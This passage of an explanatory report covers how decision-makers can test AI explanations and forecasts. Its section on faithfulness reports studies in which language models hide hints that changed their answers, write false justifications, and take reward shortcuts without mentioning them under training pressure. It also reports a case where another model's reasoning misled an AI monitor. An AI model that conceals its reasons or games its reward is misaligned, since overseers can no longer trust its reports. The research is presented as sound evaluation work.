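People had a lot to gain from help with spotting fake reviews because they are poor at it, whereas they can already tell whether a reviewer liked a beer. The row for random highlighting is the most instructive because this highlighting gave most of the benefit despite containing no information about the AI's reasons. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the real highlighting, so we can't tell from the study how much of the 10 points came from the explanation's content. Part of the gain may have come from people reading the review more carefully. Anyone testing an explanation should include a meaningless one for comparison.

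### How much could an explanation improve this decision?

Guo and colleagues also propose a way to find out, before building an explanation, whether it could help. They treat the explanation as information and value it by how much it could improve a particular decision. The analyst lists the possible states of the world and the available actions, and scores each combination. The room for improvement is the difference between the best average score anyone could achieve knowing only how common each state is and the best they could achieve by making full use of the information about each case.

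Guo and colleagues' main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that finds nothing, and 0.5 for not ordering one. From hospital records, they estimate that full use of the patient data would raise the average score by 0.12, or about a quarter, so there is room for an explanation to help.

The analyst next checks how much of this information people already use. Guo and colleagues approximated doctors' decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' reports. They found that four common kinds of explanation, including LIME, added little information beyond those decisions. Most of the possible gain would have to come from helping doctors use the scans better. Running the same check on the product reviews before the experiment would have led researchers to predict that explanations would not help.

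They also prove that a perfect reasoner who already has a model's inputs and its output gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. On this view, explanations help people because people can't extract everything from the data themselves. But a council usually hasn't seen the inputs. If it learns that the 20% comes from five outbreaks of other diseases, it gains information that even a perfect reasoner could use.

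The city can apply the test to its own vote. The reviewer's sensitivity analysis gave a probability of 0.68 that the wave will pass 600 beds, so the council is going to buy. An explanation can help with this decision only by giving the council a reason not to buy. Even an explanation that showed with certainty whether the wave will pass 600 beds would save £20 million in 32% of cases, an expected value of £6.4 million.

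A realistic explanation is worth less. Suppose there is a one in four chance that it reveals a serious fault, which would lower the probability to 0.2. If it reveals no fault, the probability rises to 0.84, so the average stays at 0.68. If the council found the fault, it would not buy, and would face an expected loss of 0.2 × £50 million = £10 million instead of spending £20 million. This would save an expected £10 million, and a one in four chance of that saving makes the explanation worth £2.5 million. But if the worst fault it could reveal lowered the probability only to 0.5, as discarding the fifth outbreak does, the council would still buy. The explanation would then be worth nothing for this vote, though the clinic's patients might still be owed one.

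Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help people do better than an AI alone, and that they help only when people can use them to verify the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues think this condition is too strict. An explanation might show a doctor that the AI is unreliable for a certain kind of patient. The doctor could then rely on other knowledge, even without being able to verify the AI's answer.

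### Whether a language model's reasons are faithful

Most current language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers have repeatedly found that this text leaves out things that changed the answer.

In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the method and repeats it on a larger scale. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic found that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

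Anthropic also rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Among the 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer, the share that mentioned it ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The size of a model was a poor guide to how often it mentioned hints. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

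| Hint | Share of influenced cases that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's hidden data | 69.9% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

A council that asks an AI forecaster for a new estimate every month should worry about the top row. If the request includes last month's figure, the forecaster may stay close to it and give other reasons for its estimate. The council can avoid this by leaving the old figure out of the request.

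Using a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that most people read. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A reviewer should therefore ask the model owner for the full reasoning.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. An earlier study, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. For the same model, or close versions of it, Anthropic found 39% and Young about 75%. Young suggests that the gap with Anthropic's figure comes from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as a mention. Even within Young's study, two ways of judging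 the same cases gave 69.7% and 82.6% overall. No single percentage therefore describes how faithful a model is, though every test found a substantial number of omissions.

An omission does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful, though any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out. They ran other tests on reasoning that had failed the hint test, such as replacing the whole text with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the text. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed another test.

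They also sampled the reasoning many times. One small model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the professor in at least one of 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when hints were hidden in the question's data or marked by black squares. Asking for the reasoning several times and reading every version is therefore worthwhile, though some influences may never appear.

The distinction between an unfaithful explanation and an incomplete one matters less to a council than to researchers who want to know how models work. If a note from the mayor's office raised the forecast, the council needs to know that, whichever kind of explanation left it out.

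*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions with opposite meanings but argues for it differently each time. A reviewer can look for this by asking whether the wave will pass 600 beds and, in a separate session, whether it will stay at or below 600. If the model answers yes both times, at least one of its arguments is a rationalisation.

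### Training that hides the reasons

A model owner can make written reasons less faithful by training the model on them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

The analysis looked for shortcuts, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, but words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

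If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number taken without mention rose from 112 to about 459. In a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

A council can't inspect how a commercial model was trained, but it can ask the owner whether any part of the training rewarded or punished the model's written reasoning. If so, clean-looking reasoning is weak evidence of good behaviour.

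Written reasons can also mislead whoever checks them, including another AI. Exame describes a simulated security exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it had only a record of the other model's actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of cases or explained the result. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped checkers find problems. A sensible precaution is to judge the actions, or the forecast and its data, before reading the reasons for them.

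### Changing the factor that the explanation names

The most direct way to check an explanation is to change the factor it names and see whether the output changes. Suppose the AI forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 that the wave will pass 600 beds, and says the main reason is that schools reopen in September. The reviewer changes the reopening date to November in the documents the forecaster reads, then asks again in a new session. If the answer is still 0.7, the September reopening probably had little effect on the forecast.

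The reviewer should write down the expected change before running the test, because almost any result can look like confirmation afterwards. The reviewer also needs to ask both versions of the question several times. If the forecaster's answers to an unchanged question vary between 0.65 and 0.75, a fall from 0.7 to 0.67 is not evidence that changing the question had an effect.

Changing things that the explanation does not name is just as important. If the documents include a press release in which the mayor promises more beds, the reviewer can remove it and run the forecast again. A fall from 0.7 to 0.5 would show that the forecast depended on something the explanation left out. The same check works on a simulation. If its owner says that schools drive the result, the reviewer can ask for one run with schools closed and another with only workplaces closed.

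The check can wrongly fail a good explanation when either of two factors is enough on its own. Delaunay gives the example of a patient with two warning signs, either of which would lead a model to recommend immediate care. Removing one sign changes nothing, so a test that removes one factor at a time would suggest that neither matters. The reviewer should also remove both together and, separately, keep both and remove everything else. If the recommendation disappears without the two signs and survives with only them, the explanation has passed a fairly hard test.

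Deleting information can also produce inputs unlike anything the model has seen, such as a medical note with half its words missing, and this damage may itself change the model's output. Replacing a fact with another plausible one, as with the school date, avoids much of this problem.

A reviewer can test an explanation method in a similar way, by planting a known cause and checking whether the method finds it. Delaunay planted hidden rules in the instructions to decision models and then applied KernelSHAP. When either of two triggers was enough to activate a rule, the usual version of KernelSHAP found 57.1% to 82.1% of the trigger pairs, depending on the model. A version that measured the output on a different scale found 89.3% to 100%. Nobody could have learned from real cases that the usual version missed so many, because the true causes there are unknown.

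### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Some researchers think that explaining opaque models is a mistake. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An interpretable model is one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules.

Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a person affected by the model cannot tell whether their case is among the 10% where it is wrong.

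Rudin's other main argument is that opaque models are often unnecessary. When the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the secret program for predicting reoffending. A list of three rules does about as well on data from a Florida county. It predicts another arrest within two years if a person

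- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- has more than three earlier offences.

A defendant can check the rules of an interpretable model and point out a mistake in the record. Rudin therefore proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder proposal would require anyone who sells an opaque model to report how well interpretable methods do on the same problem.

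One reply is that simple models are much less accurate on images and text, where neural networks have made most of their progress. Rudin's group has built image models that show similar parts of known examples as the reasons for their answers, with only a small loss of accuracy. These models are easier to follow than an ordinary network but much harder to follow than a model made of three rules.

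The philosopher Alex John London, also in 2019, objected that medicine has long relied on drugs such as lithium without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that they work. Whether decision-makers need to understand what they rely on is a question about how much weight to give a forecast. The apartment experiments also suggest that an interpretable model still needs a reviewer, because even a model with two visible weights did not help people catch its mistakes.

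Rudin's rule is also hard to apply to scenario forecasts. It covers cases where an interpretable model is equally accurate, which people can check for reoffending because they know whether thousands of past defendants were rearrested. Nobody can compare two models' accuracy on a pandemic that has not happened, or on the climate of 2100. A specialist can read the equations in an epidemic simulation one at a time, and much of the difficulty in understanding the simulation comes from how many there are. The city's one-line formula would be easier to read, but the council could not use it to find out what happens if the infection mainly strikes people over 80.

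The milder proposal suits the council, which can ask the model owner to run a simple model alongside the complicated one and explain any large difference. METR did something like this with a simplified model of AI progress, which supported the main conclusions of a bigger one. If the two models agree, the council can rely mainly on the one its members understand. If they disagree, the owner should be able to say which extra detail causes the difference, and the reviewer can test that by removing the detail from the complicated model.

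### Mechanisms that people can test without the model

In April 2026, Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues argued in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that long-range projections of energy use have too poor a record to support large decisions. Solar power, for example, was largely absent from projections at the turn of the century and is now central to energy planning. The researchers would rather use a model to discover a mechanism, a chain of cause and effect that people can state in ordinary words and test without the model.

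They distinguish four kinds of statement that a modeller might make. Applied to the city, they would be:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | When we raised both shares, the model's demand went from 400 beds to 1,200. |
| Predictive | The city will need 1,200 beds. |
| Prescriptive | The city should buy 400 beds. |
| Diagnostic | When patients arrive over fewer days, more of them are in hospital at once. |

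They consider predictions in this field inherently unreliable and think a model can't justify telling society what to do. They also think a descriptive statement is only about the model, so a Shapley breakdown proves nothing about causes. The diagnostic statement is about hospitals, so a doctor who has never seen the model can dispute it.

Elder and colleagues take their main example from a study of nuclear power plants that store heat. In the study's model, adding these plants reduced the need for wind power, batteries and gas. This result described the model's output but didn't explain it, so the researchers looked at what the plants did hour by hour. A plant could store heat in the middle of the day, while cheap solar power supplied electricity, and then use a larger turbine to generate more electricity when demand was high, which did the job of an expensive battery. An engineer can check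 this explanation with a calculation about one plant, and can show if it is wrong without discrediting the rest of the study.

Before presenting a mechanism, the modeller should try to disprove it. Elder and colleagues suggest testing five possibilities: a bug caused the result; other reasonable inputs would change it; another reasonable way of representing the system would change it; no real-world mechanism can account for it; or a different explanation fits equally well.

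Simple arithmetic is enough to put the city's mechanism through the same tests. Suppose 4,000 patients arrive evenly over 40 days and each stays for eight. Then 100 arrive each day, and 800 are in hospital at once, which is 20% of the total. If the same patients arrive over 20 days, 1,600 are in hospital at once, or 40%. The calculation doesn't use a program, so a software bug can't explain the result. If patients stay for four days instead of eight, both numbers halve, but the faster wave still needs twice as many beds.

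The last test is harder to pass. In the fifth outbreak, 40% of patients were in hospital at the peak. A fast wave could explain this, but so could a slow wave with 16-day stays, or a hospital that counted outpatients by mistake. The hospital's admission and discharge dates would show which of these happened, and the reviewer can ask for them without involving the model owner.

Elder and colleagues accept that decision-makers often need a recommendation quickly, and they call their own principles idealistic. Their approach is also not enough for the council, because a mechanism can be real but too weak to matter. The council has to decide whether the probability of passing 600 beds is above 0.4. Even if it knows that fast waves need more beds, it still needs the daily admission records from the cities the infection reached earlier to estimate how fast this wave will be.

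## Checking past performance

The reviewer can also use admission records from the cities that the infection reached earlier to check any forecasts the model owner made for those cities. Besides the records, this check requires only the forecasts and proof that the owner made them beforehand, so the owner does not have to explain the model.

### Scoring a probability

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The council's reviewer put the probability of the wave passing 600 beds at 0.68. If it does, the score is 0.32² ≈ 0.10, and if it doesn't, 0.68² ≈ 0.46. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

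If the true probability is *q*, the average score of a forecaster who says *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the other is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the forecaster does best on average by reporting their true estimate. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 0.5, doesn't give this incentive because it scores 0.51 and 0.99 the same. The reviewer can't tell from one wave whether 0.68 was a better forecast than 0.9, so they have to average over many events.

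Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Good forecasts need it, but it is easy to achieve without knowing anything useful. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of 100 cardinals choosing a pope from among themselves. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second is worse calibrated, because one in five front-runners won instead of one in ten, but is more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the second forecaster ahead, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

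The Brier score can itself mislead disaster planners, because it can reward skill on other questions more than foresight of rare events. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but guesses at the coin tosses scores 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but some skill at the coin tosses scores about 0.1, which is better. An emergency planner would want the first forecaster, and should ask for a separate score on rare events.

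### Scoring a range

Many models give a range instead of a probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges. If a model's owner describes its ranges as 80% intervals, coverage should be about 80%.

Suppose the model owner has given 80% intervals for 20 independent outcomes, and 11 fell inside. A calibrated model would average 16. The chance that it would do as badly as 11 is

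Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(20 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 11, ≈ 0.01

A calibrated model would do this badly about 1% of the time, so the ranges are almost certainly too narrow.

Independence matters here. If the 20 outcomes were 20 weeks from four waves, and the weeks of each wave all fell inside or all fell outside, the owner had only four independent trials. A calibrated model would miss at least two waves out of four 18% of the time, so two misses would be weak evidence against it. Small samples can also make a bad model look acceptable. If the owner's 80% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes in the long run, 13 or more out of 20 independent outcomes will still fall inside them 42% of the time.

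An owner can achieve perfect coverage by giving very wide ranges, so the reviewer should also use a score that penalises width. The interval score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower is better. On the reviewer's earlier assumptions, the 80% interval for the city runs from about 360 to 1,760 beds. Suppose the owner had given an 80% interval of 400 to 1,000. If the wave needs 900 beds, the owner scores 600 and the reviewer 1,400. If it needs 1,100, the reviewer still scores 1,400, but the owner scores 600 + 10 × 100 = 1,600.

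Scores also need a baseline, because some outcomes are easy to predict. For an epidemic, a simple baseline is to assume that next month will look like this week. For weather, it is the average for the time of year. If a complicated model can't beat the baseline, the council could have had an equally good forecast by using the baseline instead.

### Why scenarios are harder to score

At most one of the city's three scenarios will come true. The model forecast a peak of 800 beds if 20% of people catch the infection. If 17% catch it instead, none of the scenarios will have come true, and a peak of 700 beds would neither confirm nor refute that forecast.

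Warnings can also change the outcome. If the figure of 800 beds frightens people into staying at home, the city may need only 500. The forecast will look wrong even if it was right about what would have happened otherwise. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) discusses this as the prophet's dilemma and suggests making conditional forecasts instead, for example one for if people carry on as usual and one for if they stay at home. But the forecast still influences which condition comes about. If a model always gives alarming numbers for carrying on as usual, those numbers might never be tested, because people would always stay at home.

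### How the Scenario Modeling Hub scored itself

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has made one of the most thorough attempts to deal with these problems. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it ran 16 rounds of projections and published 14 of them. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next three to twelve months, usually under four scenarios. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) separated errors due to assumptions that did not come true from errors the models would have made even if the assumptions had come true.

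They first checked the assumptions. The hub normally chose a low and a high value for each main uncertainty, such as vaccine uptake, hoping that the truth would fall between them. It did in 14 of the 19 cases they could check. But new variants invalidated the assumptions in half of the published rounds, after an average of 22 weeks. That is about the length of a winter, so a health service could have used the scenarios to plan for the coming season but not the following year.

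To test the models, Howerton and colleagues discarded the weeks after an unexpected variant became dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario closest to what had happened, or two if they could not tell from the data which was closer. This left 31% of the original material. They then scored each model and the ensemble, which combines all the models' projections into one.

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
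|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's error relative to "no change" baseline | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's error relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

The single models were badly overconfident. Their 95% intervals should have missed one outcome in 20 and typically missed more than half. The ensemble missed about one in five, still four times the intended rate, but it clearly outperformed an assumption of no change. Forecasts made only four weeks ahead did better than the ensemble, as expected, because they used newer data for most of the period.

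For hospitals, the most worrying result is that the ensemble's central projection caught only 24% of increases. When it missed one, it had usually projected that numbers would stay flat rather than fall. The upper end of its range caught 46% of increases but also gave more false alarms. Performance varied a lot between waves. The hub missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, although its assumptions about how easily Delta spread were about right. It projected the first Omicron wave well, helped by early data from South Africa.

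Picking the closest scenario afterwards favours the hub, as Howerton and colleagues acknowledge, because ordinary forecasters get only one attempt. It also does not fully separate good models from lucky ones. If the models were sound, the closest scenario should have scored best, but it did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, a scenario with less accurate assumptions scored at least as well, so some of the hub's successes came from errors that cancelled out.

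The same could happen in the city. Suppose 15% of people catch the infection and hospitals need 900 beds at the peak. The central scenario projected 800 beds, only 100 too few, but it assumed too many infections. If the reviewer reruns the model with the true 15%, it projects only 600 beds, so the overestimate of infections hid most of a 300-bed error. Howerton and colleagues suggest this kind of rerun as a better test of calibration. The council's contract could require the owner to keep the original version of the model and rerun it after the wave with the values that hospitals recorded.

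### The 23,000 deaths

Some model results estimate what would have happened if events had gone differently, so rerunning the model cannot check them against an outcome. For example, the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic reported in November 2025 on how ministers had made decisions. The headline finding, reported in the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, was that introducing lockdown a week late had led to 23,000 more deaths in England's first wave.

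The figure of 23,000 came from a model. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London had given evidence, based on a paper by Knock and colleagues, that acting earlier would have cut deaths up to 1 July 2020 by 48%. The Inquiry subtracted the model's estimate of deaths had action come earlier from the actual number.

Nobody can observe what would have happened in spring 2020 with an earlier lockdown, but a reviewer can check whether the model reproduces the deaths that did occur, and whether its estimate of lockdown's effect matches what happened in countries that acted sooner. A good fit to recorded deaths is not enough to confirm the forecast, because Koenen and colleagues found that models can fit the same deaths and still imply different explanations for them.

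In February 2026, Johnston reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson had accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. The Office for Statistics Regulation made a narrower criticism in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It objected to the summary's statement that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths, but did not question the Inquiry's conclusions. It had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, whereas the summary had credited the whole effect to lockdown.

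Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was "too definitive" and said the Inquiry had strengthened its checks on statistics in summaries. On the voluntary measures, he replied that the paper had not made this clear and that it did not change the position. That is a fair defence of the overall finding, which rested on much other evidence, but a poor defence of the number, because moving both sets of measures forward would presumably save more lives than moving only one. The figure of 23,000 is therefore probably too high for the effect described in the summary. Before quoting a counterfactual, an official should ask the modeller exactly what differs between the two runs.

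### A hurricane model with a record

Hardly anyone can understand how Google DeepMind's hurricane model works, but anyone can check its forecasts against what storms did. The model contains no physics equations. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, explains in a report by Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns in old records that are too subtle for a person to extract.

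According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the model predicted storms' tracks better than every other publicly available model in the season up to 6 September. It also beat the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and had beaten them at most time ranges in 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

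The model did less well on wind strength, where it only matched the official forecasts, and a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases did best. The National Weather Service, the center's parent agency, urges people to follow the official forecast because over many storms it is more skilful and consistent than any single model. Franklin's figures contradict the claim about skill for storm tracks but give some support to the claim about consistency. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the AI model had the smallest average error, but its predicted track swung back and forth, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A mayor who has to order an evacuation may reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate forecast that does not reverse itself every six hours. The center's forecasters use the AI model in making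 their own forecasts, so the two are not really rivals.

The AI model has earned trust through its record, and the conditions for such a record were unusually good:

- Many trials. Forecasters can run the model every few hours for every storm in the Atlantic and Pacific.
- Fast feedback. Five days later, everyone knows where the storm went.
- Stable conditions. Next month's hurricanes obey the same physics as those in the records, in oceans that change slowly.
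- Outcomes that ignore the forecast. A warning may empty a town, but it does not turn the storm.

People with no stake in the model also track its accuracy. The National Hurricane Center publishes a yearly comparison of its forecasts with what happened, and Franklin, who no longer works there, compiles his own.

A model's record covers only what people have scored. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025, but Local 10 reports that its forecasts of wind strength were worse than assuming the historical average. Someone who trusted its strength forecasts because of its record on tracks would have badly underestimated how strong the storms were.

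A forecast of the economy or the climate in 2050 meets none of these conditions. A century has room for only four separate 25-year forecasts, and the result of each comes too late for most of the people who used it. Policy and technology will also have changed by 2050, partly in response to the forecast. A good record of forecasting next year's growth or next week's weather is some evidence of competence, but it does not test the assumptions that matter most over 25 years, such as how fast clean energy spreads.

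### Language models against expert forecasters

Forecasters based on language models now have a record too, though a shorter one. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding results in past forecasting contests. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November by extrapolation.

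In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024. The forecasters had also worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. The institute had mentioned the forecasts' age in its caveats, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

Live contests avoid the problem of an old human baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be significant. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now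 beats some of the best human forecasters*. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, but he thinks the systems are now close to the best people. On questions that resolve within a few months, AI systems and the best human forecasters seem about level.

Much of the AI systems' success, however, may come from reading other people's forecasts. About half the ForecastBench questions come from four prediction sites, two of which let people bet on events, and entrants normally see the site's probability from ten days earlier. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that anyone who submitted this number unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without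 the site's number and 68.1 with it, which is still less than they would have scored by copying it. The superforecasters, at 75.6, and the best AI system, at 76.6, scored higher than copying would. A council that wants a forecast for its own hospitals will have no such number to give the system, so it should ask how the system scores without one.

The council also needs conditional forecasts ("if A happens, how likely is B?"). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in an earlier test by the institute, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters.

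Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Cities tend to close schools when a wave of infection is already bad, so an AI forecaster might rightly predict more hospital patients if the schools close than if they stay open. A council that kept schools open for this reason would be making a serious mistake. It needs to know what closing them would cause, and a record of ordinary conditional forecasts can't show how well the AI predicts that. The institute is studying the problem with a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

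### Testing forecasters on the past

Live tests take months, so developers often run backtests, in which they ask an AI system about past events as if those events had not yet happened. The answers can leak into a backtest in many ways.

The wording of a question can reveal its answer. Suppose that in 2026 a developer collects resolved questions and includes "Will the city's demand pass 600 beds before 2030?" The answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way.

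A search engine can reveal the answer even if the developer restricts it to old pages. Websites update pages without changing the date, and engines rank old pages using what people care about now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

A model may also score well on past events because it memorised the outcomes in training. Its owner usually states a cutoff date for the training data, but this date is only approximate. A common check is to compare scores before and after the cutoff and to treat much better scores on earlier events as a sign of memorisation. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check doesn't work. It tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, which they could not have memorised,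 and four of the five still did better on the earlier of these events. Training data are legitimately more informative about events just after the cutoff than about events a year later, so scores can fall over time even when a model has memorised nothing.

Even partial memory of an outcome can make a model's forecasting score misleadingly good. Suppose a model would give an event a probability of 0.4 without any memory of the outcome, but partial memory raises its forecast to 0.7, halfway to certainty. If the event happened, the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that full memory would give. To measure this effect, Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the training cutoff, where memory of outcomes ends, since the error would rise only gradually if the model were just working from older information. Alternatively, they compare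 the model with another whose training ended before all the events in question. With these methods, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the usual check would have flagged. A backtest may therefore be sound, but the developer has to provide evidence that it is.

Even a careful test may be inconclusive when there is little past data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) considers models that forecast the economy from old central-bank statements. A model trained on later news can recall from its training data that inflation rose after 2021, without inferring anything from the statement, and there are too few quarters of economic data to tell reliably which it did.

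Developers can also unintentionally choose questions that make a model look better than it is. If they write questions from news reports, most will concern things that happened, because newspapers rarely report events that didn't occur. On one such set, Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% right.

Choosing the winner of a contest has a similar effect. A system that bases all its forecasts on one election result will score very well on every related question if it guesses right. If enough systems enter, one that made a lucky guess is likely to beat one that reported its actual probabilities, and the buyer will be disappointed the following year. The council should therefore look for good results over several separate periods. Better still, it can ask the AI forecaster for weekly forecasts of admissions at its own hospitals, keep them sealed, and later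 check whether they were more accurate than assuming no change.

### What agreement between models is worth

When records are short, decision-makers often take comfort from agreement between models. Combining models does help. Outcomes fell within the range of the hub's ensemble about twice as often as within a typical single model's, partly because the hub trimmed the extremes and then averaged the models' probabilities. This preserved the models' disagreements. If half the models put the peak near 500 beds and half near 1,500, this method gives a range that includes both. Averaging the bed counts would give a narrow range around 1,000, which no model had predicted.

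How much agreement is worth depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each of *n* models has an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average error is

*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

Averaging ten models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 10% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten models still has 55% of the variance, and averaging a thousand such models is no better than averaging two independent ones.

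Epidemic models share data, scientific papers and often the scenario itself. The teams in the hub used different models, but their ensemble still missed the Delta wave, probably in part because vaccine protection faded faster than expected. AI forecasters may share even more. Dominus found 77 sets of forecasts that correlated above 0.95 with the prediction sites' probabilities, so a council that bought three of them could be paying three times for the same public forecast. Adding weak forecasters can also do harm. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 AI systems did much worse against the professionals than a team of the best ten.

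Suppose another council faces the same purchase, with the same break-even probability of 0.4, and initially puts the probability of passing 600 beds at 0.25. It consults three models. Each forecasts more than 600 beds before 80% of the waves that pass that level and before 40% of those that don't, so a warning from one model doubles the odds. The odds begin at 1 to 3. One warning raises them to 2 to 3, a probability of 0.4, which leaves the council undecided. Three independent warnings raise them to 8 to 3, a probability of 0.73, and the council should buy. But if all three modelling teams took their main assumption from the same report, as the central banks did with their estimate of climate damage, the probability may still be close to 0.4.

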